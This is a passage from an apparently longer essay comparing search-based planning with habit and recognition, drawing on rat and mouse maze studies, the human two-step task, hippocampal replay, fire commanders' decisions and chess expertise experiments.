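*Reward Bases* derives the expected visits from the probabilities of moving between places. Let T be the table of these probabilities, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount for each step of delay. The expected visits are then M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I counts the visit to the starting place and γT counts the next step. An animal can learn M without knowing T by adjusting, after each move, the stored visits for the place it has just left.

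### When the reward changes and when the route changes

Suppose a house has six rooms and one-way doors. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains 10 coins. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains 2 coins. A visitor walks both routes many times and learns that starting in room 1 is better. Delay doesn't reduce the value of the coins, so the discount factor γ is 1.

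The owner now swaps the coins, so that room 5 has 2 coins and room 6 has 10. She shows the visitor the change by taking him from room 3 to room 5 and from room 4 to room 6, several times each, but never lets him start from room 1 or room 2. Then she asks whether he would like to start in room 1 or room 2.

On another occasion, with the coins back in their original places, she swaps the doors so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. She again shows him only the second half of each route before asking him to choose. The table gives the values each method would assign to rooms 1 and 2.

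| Method | Before any change | After the coins swap | After the doors swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 10 and 2 |
| Model-based | 10 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 2 and 10 |

The model-free visitor learns new values for rooms 3 and 4, but his values for rooms 1 and 2 change only when he starts from those rooms, so he chooses wrongly both times. A visitor with a successor representation has stored that room 1 leads to one visit each to rooms 1, 3 and 5. When he learns that room 5 holds only 2 coins, his value for room 1 drops to 2 at once. But when the doors change, he updates the expected visits from room 3 and not those from room 1, so he still expects room 1 to lead to room 5. Only the planner, who follows the route one door at a time, chooses correctly both times.

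As in the rat's maze, planning pays off only once something has changed, and here especially after a change to the route.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with the same structure, run on people with sequences of three pictures instead of rooms. In an experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, people had more trouble with new routes than with new rewards. People who relied entirely on planning should cope equally well with both. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this finding, which a successor representation would predict. Another explanation is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares simulations of both kinds of learner, giving the planner a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3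 for routes.

An animal could pass a revaluation test without search by using a successor representation, so passing is weaker evidence of search. A rat that had stored a prediction of which pellet its pressing leads to would pass Adams and Dickinson's test by multiplying that prediction by the pellet's new reward. The rat would be looking ahead without searching, because it would not work through any options at the time. Tolman's findings about unrewarded exploration can also be explained without search, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models them this way.

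An animal could also pass a revaluation test by rehearsing beforehand. Daw and colleagues mention Dyna, an algorithm that trains cached values on imagined experience while the learner is doing something else. A rat that rehearsed between falling ill and seeing the lever again could correct its habits before the test. It would have used a world model, but not when it chose. A revaluation test is much better evidence of search if the route changes and the animal has no time to rehearse.

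### How a brain might choose between them

To explain the effect of long training, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain tracks how uncertain each method's values are and gives more weight to the method with less uncertainty. Early on, planning makes better use of limited experience, since learning about one door improves the forecast for every route that passes through it. Cached values need many trips to become accurate. After long practice they are reliable, while forecasts still contain errors from working through many steps with limited memory, so habit takes over.

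The theory also implies that constant change should keep planning in use, because cached values never have time to settle. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* adds that planning takes longer than habit, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the choice enough to make up for the delay. After long experience it rarely does, which may be one reason experts can often act on the first option they recognise.

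### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment can test for planning only briefly, because the animal soon discovers that the lever no longer works. Daw and colleagues designed a task that tests for planning on every trial. Seventeen people lay in a brain scanner and made 201 pairs of choices. In each pair, they first chose between two Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to them. One character led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more characters, and choosing one either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

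The informative trials are those on which the first choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose character A leads to pink with probability 0.7 and to blue with probability 0.3, B does the reverse, and the best option on each screen wins half the time. A player chooses A, reaches blue, and wins. The win raises her estimate for that blue option from 0.50 to 0.60. By the model-based formula, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57. A planner should therefore switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to blue, while a player who repeats what worked should choose A again.

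| What happened after the first choice | A habitual player tends to | A planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat it | Repeat it |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat it | Switch |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat it |

People used both methods. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as habit predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. Seven of the seventeen participants clearly showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% on planning and 61% on habit.

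The brain scans showed that prediction errors in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, reflected both model-free and model-based values. This was surprising because the striatum was thought to belong to the model-free system, whose prediction errors should ignore the links between characters and screens. The more a person planned, the more model-based the signal looked. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain may use forecasts from its world model to train its habits, which could later repeat a planner's choices without planning. AlphaZero similarly uses search to train its network.

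Experiments on animals suggest that planning and habit can work separately. When researchers damage the brain areas associated with one, the other seems to keep working fairly independently. The evidence that brains contain both systems therefore does not depend only on the two-step task, whose results have turned out to be hard to interpret.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look model-based in the two-step task under some conditions. In a version for rats, poking left usually leads to port X and poking right to port Y. One port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two occasionally swap. A well-trained rat may learn to poke left when water has lately come from X and right when it has lately come from Y. These rules are cached responses to recent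 events, but a rat following them will switch its first choice after getting water at the port that choice rarely leads to, as a planner would.

A later experiment on mice, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, addressed this problem by occasionally reversing which first choice usually leads to which port. After a reversal, the two rules stop working, but a planner only needs to update its model. Pereira and colleagues report that mice in another two-step task inferred which port was currently good and acted on that, as the critics had suspected.

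A habit that uses a little memory can look like planning. *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* describes a simulated task that most agents solved by planning from remembered sequences. A model-free learner could also solve it by treating the last three observations as its current situation, but it took much longer to learn because it then had a very large number of situations to learn about.

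People who plan in the two-step task can also appear to mix planning with habit if they misunderstand the task, as Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020. When the researchers gave participants fuller instructions in the form of a story, their choices were almost entirely model-based. The 39% in the original experiment may therefore partly measure how well people understood the task.

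People also have little reason to plan in the original two-step task, because planning earns hardly any more than habit does, according to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of planning in the two-step task, but a board game revealed a planning deficit in people with damage to part of the frontal cortex. A low planning score may therefore reflect the task more than the person's ability to plan.

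### New goals in new mazes

Pereira and colleagues returned to mazes for a task that mice could not easily solve by habit. They built a grid of 36 small towers with removable walkways between them. On each trial a light came on at a randomly chosen tower, and a thirsty mouse had to go there for water. The next trial started from that tower, so the mouse seldom repeated a journey.

A mouse could do fairly well in an ordinary maze by always heading toward the light that marks the goal. Pereira and colleagues therefore generated 170,000 layouts by computer and picked two in which the shortest route often starts by leading away from the goal. They trained eight mice on a fully connected grid, then on a hand-designed maze, then on the two chosen layouts. At junctions where the shortest route departed from the direct line to the goal, the mice did only slightly better than chance on their first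 day in the hand-designed maze, but well above chance from the first day in each of the two later mazes.

The mice learned so quickly that they are unlikely to have relied on habit, with a separate set of values stored for each of the 36 goals. A mouse storing values this way would learn nothing about the other goals from any one of them, and would have to start again in every new maze. The speed of learning does not prove that the mice searched, since they might have learned roughly how far apart the towers were by each route and then moved to whichever neighbouring tower was closer to the light. Pereira and colleagues say more work is needed to identify the mechanism.

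### Paths that run ahead of the rat

Brain recordings offer more direct evidence. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out which spot their activity represents, and sometimes it is different from the animal's current location.

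Rats often pause at a junction and look one way and then the other, a behavior Tolman called *vicarious trial and error*. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded place cells during such pauses. The position these cells represented moved ahead of the rat, down one arm of the maze and then the other.

Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found longer sequences of place-cell firing in rats in an open arena two metres square. *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks* describes how they recorded about 250 cells while the rats alternated between finding a reward placed at random in one of 36 locations and returning to a known home. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in an order that traced a path there, including from starting points it had not used before.

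In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people's brains also replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more strongly when planning was more useful. After the outcome, replay favoured paths that people had not visited recently, which suggests that it was helping to preserve memories and that replay in the hippocampus is not always part of planning.

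It is also unclear how far planning sequences extend beyond the hippocampus. *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex* found none in the frontal cortex of mice sampling an odour, though its recording method may have missed weak activity.

### Switching off the hippocampus

If the sequences guide choices, an animal without a working hippocampus should plan badly. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody tested this in 2017. They trained rats on a two-step task in which the first choice led to its usual port 80% of the time, then used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence nerve cells in either the upper part of the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Silencing either region made the rats' choices less model-based, according to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*. *Goal-directed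 behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* says that silencing the hippocampus selectively impaired planning.

The two effects may have different causes. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, a later study using the same task, concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex helps rats learn what each port is worth but does not help them choose. Silencing a region can therefore impair planning even if that region does not compare options.

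The objection about sophisticated habits also applies to Miller's task, because the links between choices and ports never changed. The rats hardly used simple model-free learning, and *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* mentions their long training as a possible reason. But on the usual theory, long training should have produced more habit. Rats that had learned the two rules described above would also have looked like almost pure planners.

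Silencing the hippocampus has given mixed results in mazes. Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues, in *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, found that silencing its upper part changed how rats hesitated at junctions. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) repeated the navigation task in which researchers had found sequences that traced new paths home, and silencing the hippocampus barely affected the rats' performance. Either the sequences were not guiding the rats, or another part of the brain could guide them without the sequences. Evidence from humans hints that the hippocampus matters more in some tasks than in others. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* found strong planning signals in the hippocampus when the two-step task was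 presented as a game about travelling between planets, whereas studies that used abstract shapes had found much weaker ones.

### Networks that learn when to plan

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a small artificial network to show how a brain might combine habit with planning. The task was to find a hidden goal in a 4 × 4 grid maze, then return to it from random places as often as possible, all within 20 seconds. At each moment, the network could move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a path of up to eight steps, which took 120 milliseconds. To imagine a path, it chose moves using its policy and predicted where they would lead using its world model. It then received the path as input, along with a prediction of whether the path reached the goal.

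The network learned through training when to plan before acting. It did so on about 30% of occasions, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just arrived in a new place. The 94 people who played the same game also paused longer in those situations. A person's thinking time correlated weakly but positively (0.19) with the network's tendency to plan at the same point. The correlation fell to 0.07 when Jensen and colleagues controlled for distance from the goal.

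When an imagined path reached the goal, the network became more likely to make the first move on that path, and when the path missed, it became less likely to. When Jensen and colleagues forced the network to imagine more paths before moving, it needed fewer steps to reach the goal. Most of this benefit disappeared when they let the network run for just as long but hid the results from it, so most of the gain came from the predicted outcomes rather than the extra computation. This meets the definition of search over consequences, though the network tries only one path at a time and its habits influence which path it tries. Jensen and colleagues built in the ability to imagine paths, so the experiment doesn't show whether training alone would produce it.

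Jensen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in recordings from rats in a maze whose walls changed between sessions. The paths replayed in the rats' hippocampus mostly did not cross the new walls, and they passed through the goal more often than chance would predict. A rat was also more likely to start along a path it had just replayed if that path reached the goal. The rat might already have been about to go that way, so the researchers also looked at times when a rat replayed several paths in a row without moving. The later paths reached the goal more often than the first, as they would if each one improved the next. The researchers concede that the rats may instead have been less likely to replay another path after a successful one.

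*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a follow-up from 2025 with further versions in 2026, suggests that some planning may not require trying paths one after another. It proposes that the frontal cortex represents many future moments at once, and that its activity settles into a pattern that forms a consistent path to reward. A reviewer objected that the network receives the rewards for each future time and place as inputs. Working out those rewards is part of planning, so the inputs may already contain most of the answer.

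The same paper suggests that the striatum learns quick responses for stable surroundings, the hippocampus helps where the layout stays the same but rewards shift, and the frontal cortex helps where things change within a familiar structure. In really new surroundings, the brain would use slower, explicit search, guided by partial plans from the frontal cortex. This proposal fits the idea that search matters more as novelty increases, but the usual experiments can hardly test it, because they change a reward, a goal or a wall in a kind of task that the animal already knows. The paper also acknowledges that simpler mechanisms may handle many of these changes.

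## Field experts who act on the first option they recognise

Unlike an animal in most planning experiments, a fire commander faces an unfamiliar building, an unknown number of people inside and a moving fire, often with less than a minute to choose. In 1985 the American psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to learn how experienced commanders do this. They expected a commander to weigh only two options because there would be no time for more. But the first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he only followed protocol, according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from Klein's company, ShadowBox Training.

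### Interviews about 156 decisions

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. The interviews covered 32 incidents, mostly fires, which the researchers or the commanders chose because they were unusual or hard to command. Each commander first described the whole incident. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and went through it again, asking what the commander had seen and known at each point, and what else they could have done.

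A decision point was any moment at which the commander could have acted differently. Commanders often couldn't think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish beginner might have done, or suggested one themselves. The interviews produced 156 decision points, and the commanders had dealt with 78% of them in under a minute. The table lists a fire at an oil pumping station separately because it was unlike anything the local crews had seen.

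| How the commander chose | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and its usual response | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Commanders therefore relied on recognition at 81% of the decision points and compared options at less than 12%. (Elsewhere Klein and colleagues count 16 comparisons, not 18.) Even the comparisons were simple. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and could use either what was left of the staircase or a hand ladder. He chose the ladder because it was safer, and considered nothing else.

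### Matching, diagnosing and imagining

Klein and colleagues built the *recognition-primed decision model* from these interviews. In its simplest form, a simple match, an expert recognises a type of situation and so knows what to aim for, what to watch, what will probably happen next and what people usually do. The expert then takes that usual action. One commander was walking round a burning factory when he saw flames coming through a wall, and he ordered his crew to turn their hoses on that spot before he had finished his inspection.

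By the mid-1990s Klein had added a variant for cases in which the expert first has to work out what is going on. In one example, the commander at an apartment building fire found flames in a basement laundry chute and sent a crew upstairs to attack the fire from above. Then he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front of the building. He pictured the fire climbing the chute to the fourth floor and spreading along the corridor, and realised that he could no longer contain it without great risk to the residents. He called for more crews and switched to getting people out. In the version of this story in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), everyone escaped but the building was lost. The commander's mental picture was a hypothesis about how the fire had already spread, not a forecast of what his options would lead to.

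Sometimes an expert acts without diagnosing the problem. A fire officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water on the apparent source of the fire, with little effect. The room was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why the room was like this, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do. Leaving a building when a fire behaves oddly may be a cached response, and here it protected the crew from a danger he had not foreseen.

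In the model's remaining variant, an expert who isn't sure an option will work uses *mental simulation*, which means imagining carrying it out. According to ShadowBox Training, the expert goes ahead if the imagined result is good. If not, the expert modifies the option, takes another look at the situation or moves on to the next option.

### One minute on an overpass

One of the rescues illustrates mental simulation. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, half-conscious and face down, on the metal supports of a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The commander considered four ways to secure her.

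| Option | What the commander foresaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsley harness, the standard equipment | It fastens from the front, and turning her over would endanger her and the crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. | Rejected |
| Howd strap, the usual alternative | It also fastens from the front, with the same problems. | Rejected |
| Howd strap, used in a new way | He could think of no method simple enough to talk the crew through. | Rejected |
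| Ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder | It fastens easily from behind with one buckle, and a rope could tie it to the crew above. | Adopted |

All this took less than a minute. The commander judged each option on its own, without comparing it with the others, and stopped at the first that seemed good enough.

His forecast was wrong. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander later thought he should have tied a rope to her wrists, but the idea hadn't come to him at the time because crews no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool. He had searched, but his world model left out the fit of the belt, and the rope wasn't among the options he considered.

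In another case, the commander imagined only one option. A driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors wouldn't open, and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic tool normally used to pry cars apart. The commander noticed that the posts supporting the roof had been severed. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the body and how to support the back. He ran through this at least twice, found no problem, and ordered the rescue, which succeeded.

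### A very narrow search

People who think learned responses are enough can cite the 127 decisions that commanders made by recognition in incidents selected for being difficult, while those who think search is necessary can cite the overpass incident, where the commander did search over consequences. He considered one option at a time and gave each a pass or a fail instead of ranking them. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found a similar process in chess grandmasters, who explored a favourite move more and more deeply.

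The figure of 81% doesn't settle whether commanders search over consequences, because Klein and colleagues counted how often commanders compared options, not how often they predicted an option's results. They report that in most of the 127 cases the commander knew immediately what to do, but they don't say how often a commander imagined the result of an action before taking it. Their data are strong evidence against the textbook picture of a decision-maker who lists options and scores each on every criterion, but weaker evidence against search in the broader sense that the safety argument depends on.

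Experience also makes a narrow search practical. Suppose each idea a person has stands the same chance, q, of being good enough. On average, the person must imagine 1/q ideas to find one that passes. An expert with q = 0.8 needs 1.25 ideas, while a beginner with q = 0.05 needs 20. At ten seconds per idea, the expert takes about 13 seconds and the beginner takes more than three minutes, and a fire may be out of control by then.

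Klein and colleagues contrast their model with Donald Campbell's theory of blind variation, which they take to mean that people generate options at random. In their model, most of the skill lies in generating a good option first. But an expert who imagines an option before using it is still testing it, as Campbell thought people must.

### Experiments on first ideas

*Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, on Gary Klein's website, says the model's most important claim is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first. Researchers can test this where they can judge an option's quality independently. Klein, Wolf and colleagues studied the question in chess in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), and sports psychologists soon studied it in ball games.

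Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed that people doing a familiar but loosely defined task think of two or three options and choose the first. In their work on handball, about 60% of players' final choices were the first option they had thought of. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, extended this research with a two-year study of players at several skill levels.

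Other results from sport are harder to interpret. *When to blink and when to think* found that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were the most intuitive players, so their skill may explain both the preference and the better choices. *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching?* found no significant difference in the quality of first choices between more and less skilled soccer players and coaches, although the test was too weak to rule out a difference.

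Chess provides clearer evidence because players have ratings and computers can evaluate moves. Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud, in an experiment that Vidulich and Tsang describe in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026). The table shows how often players chose the first move they had mentioned.

| Players | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
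|---|---|---|
| Stronger (average rating 2194) | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker (average rating 1836) | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players could usually rely on their first idea in an easy position, but in a difficult one they dropped it nearly four times out of five. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. Neither group played its best by recognition alone, though a difficult chess position isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one.

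The quality of first ideas also depends on skill. In 2022 Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues studied 34 players, some of them grandmasters, and found that the first move a player thought of tended to be better than the second, and the second better than the third. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 92 players who were weaker on average. The players had 15 seconds to give a first move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to decide. They kept their first move only 37% of the time, and it was not significantly better than their later ones. Higher-rated players tended to list more moves, although Raab and colleagues had predicted that better players would think of fewer.

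### What interviews can miss

All of Klein's evidence from the fireground came from people's memories, which could mislead. A commander might have compared two options in a second and forgotten doing so, or made up a tidy account afterwards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued that people often cannot report what influenced their own choices.

Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked commanders to recreate what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than simply asking why they did something. The interviewers also looked first for signs that a commander had compared options, and accepted another account only when they found none. Commanders insisted that they had not considered the alternatives the interviewers suggested. If the commanders had just been saying what the interviewers wanted to hear, they would probably have reported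 more comparisons.

This is a good answer to the charge that the interviewers led the commanders, but it can't rule out that commanders compared options too quickly to notice. The researchers also didn't formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. They admit that their time estimates left out the time a commander spent understanding the situation, which was often the most important part of the decision. The doubt about memory applies equally to mental simulation, because the only evidence that the commanders imagined anything is their own accounts.

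Later studies relied less on people's memories of past events. Observers followed 17 senior firefighters at command posts during a large forest fire and found that they, too, relied heavily on recognition, most of all in the areas they knew best. Moxley and colleagues recorded players' thoughts as they had them and found much more deliberation than Klein's interviews did. But the players had five minutes per move, which is longer than most fire commanders have.

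Careful interviews can also uncover knowledge that experts don't know they have. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. Asked about particular babies, they described a set of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. The interviews identified the signs the nurses were recognising, but they don't show whether the nurses also compared options.

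### When intuition can be trusted

Klein had spent much of his career documenting the successes of intuition, and Daniel Kahneman its errors. When they looked for their points of disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue brings to mind something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people should trust an expert's intuition only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing largely meet both conditions. Picking shares and forecasting politics decades ahead do not, and experience in those fields mostly makes people more confident rather than more accurate.

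People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

Experts can't tell from how an intuition feels whether the conditions for reliable intuition hold, because a mistaken intuition feels just like a sound one. They are also often skilled at only some of the tasks in their job. An analyst may judge a company's prospects well and still have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

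When cues are weak, a fixed formula can do better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate than clinicians in 63 of them, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. The formulas did better largely because they were consistent, and they did so without predicting the results of different actions.

The two conditions concern intuition, but search also needs a regular world, because it depends on accurate forecasts. Search is more useful than intuition when the world is regular but the expert has not yet learned how the relevant part of it behaves, if the expert can get usable forecasts elsewhere.

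### A fire that nobody recognised

The oil pumping station fire was one such case. In midwinter, a storage tank ruptured and the oil caught fire, creating a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Pipes from the site ran under the whole town, there was no water supply, and other tanks seemed ready to explode. Fire companies arrived from six small towns, but none had fought such a fire before.

The chiefs compared options or constructed new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points (55%), compared with 13% in the other incidents. This fits the idea that people turn from recognition to search when a problem is unfamiliar. But the chiefs usually made these decisions as a group, and Klein and colleagues point out that some of the deliberation may have come from the need to agree.

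Deliberating didn't help the chiefs much. They worked hard to think of options but couldn't judge them, because they didn't know what to expect. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. After two days of little progress, they spent the third just planning. They then brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size and who saw immediately what to do. The fire took a week to contain. It was novel to the chiefs but not to the consultants, whose knowledge from earlier fires made the main difference.

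Part of the chiefs' difficulty may have been coming up with options at all. *Option generation in decision making* concludes that inventing options in less familiar settings requires different abilities from choosing among options someone else provides.

An expert also has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein regard this as a mark of real expertise, and mention doctors who sense that a case fits no pattern they know and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Vidulich and Tsang describe the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 hours of flying between them but didn't recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits, so they never began the procedure for dealing with it. According to one analysis that Vidulich and Tsang cite, pilots who train mostly on typical events may be badly prepared to recognise anything else.

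## Looking ahead and pattern recognition in human chess

Psychologists have often used chess to study how much of an expert's skill comes from search and how much from recognition, because a computer can score every alternative move. Firefighting doesn't allow this, since nobody can rerun a fire to find out whether a different order would have worked better.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research in the late 1930s. In *Thought and choice in chess* (1978), the revised translation of his 1946 book, he tried to explain why masters find good moves that weak players overlook. He gave players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move.

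According to Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), de Groot found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters may even have considered slightly fewer moves. But they thought mostly about good moves, while weaker players spent a long time working out the consequences of bad ones. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Fernand Gobet repeats de Groot's remark that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

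The psychologist Dennis Holding thought de Groot had too few players to detect a difference in depth. De Groot's weaker players were also very good, rated about 600 points above average. Later experiments with a wider range of players found a difference. In data that Neil Charness published in 1981, players looked about half a *ply* further ahead for every 200 rating points, where a ply is one move by one side.

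### Real and scrambled positions

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, which masters could do almost perfectly. Chase and Simon repeated this experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others were random arrangements of the same pieces.

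| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game, 24–26 pieces | 16 correct | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Pieces placed at random | Fewer than 4 | Fewer than 4 | Fewer than 4 |

The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were scrambled, so it did not come from better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which the two researchers called *chunks*. If a master can recall 20 pieces but has room in short-term memory for only about five items, each item must be a group of four or five pieces.

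The master did not need to have seen a whole position before to reconstruct it. In a further test with nine positions, he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four whose games he recognised and 79% in the other five. A chess position can therefore be new as a whole but consist mostly of familiar parts, like a new sum that someone works out from memorised single-digit sums.

The master's accuracy did depend on how ordinary a position looked. He placed 81% of the pieces correctly in these nine positions, but only 62% in the earlier ones, some of which came from weaker players' games or were taken partway through an exchange of pieces. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable".

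*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that specifying a position likely to occur in a master game takes at most about 50 bits of information, while specifying any legal position takes about 143. Likely positions therefore make up less than one in 10²⁷ of the legal ones, which is why a stock of patterns can cover so many of the likely ones.

Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even with scrambled positions. People also start learning the patterns early. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes an experiment in which beginners rebuilt real positions more accurately than random ones.

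Remembering a position is different from choosing a move, however, and Chase and Simon thought that masters use recognition to guide a search when they choose. In their theory, a familiar pattern suggests a move, the player imagines the board after that move, and patterns on the imagined board suggest the next move.

### The claim that experts do not deliberate

In 1986, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further, describing five stages of skill and arguing that people at the highest stage rarely deliberate about ordinary tasks. In their view, such experts take in a situation as a whole and respond to it without first identifying its parts.

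Chassy and colleagues tested part of this claim on 63 players, ranging from candidate masters to eight players rated above 2700, a level that only 39 players worldwide had reached at the time. Each player saw 56 positions from recent games for five seconds each and judged on a seven-point scale which side was better. The researchers compared these judgements with a chess program's.

Better players made smaller errors, and rating accounted for 44% of the variation in error. So strong players can judge a position well with almost no time to work through moves. But players of all levels did worse on positions with about 25 pieces than on those with about 16. Chassy and colleagues argue that the number of pieces should matter if experts assemble their view of the board from chunks, because a fuller board has more chunks to find, but not if they see the board as a whole.

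This is only moderate evidence against the Dreyfus brothers. The crowded positions also allowed more moves, about 40 on average instead of 29, so they may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Participants did not have to choose a move, and the experiment did not measure how much they would have benefited from more time. The brothers' claim is about ordinary tasks, so even if it is true, experts might still need to deliberate about unfamiliar ones.

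### What happens when players have less time

If chess skill is mostly recognition, players should lose little when they have no time to search. Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall reported in 1988 that masters played about as well at five seconds a move as at two minutes, while weaker players got worse. But they judged the quality of play by two grandmasters' grades of the moves, which did not distinguish masters from weaker players even in games at normal speed.

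In 1996 Gobet and Herbert Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once. They estimated that he played about 100 rating points below his usual level while dividing his attention between the boards, and they considered this a slight loss. Critics replied that it would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth. A player 100 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 64%, so whether the loss is slight depends on what it is compared with. Gobet later added four matches and reported a median performance rating of 2682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

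In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. That is less than 5% of the normal time, or about 7.5 seconds a move according to Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*. Burns found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' normal ratings (a correlation of 0.9). As he predicted, blitz also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players, but less so at higher levels.

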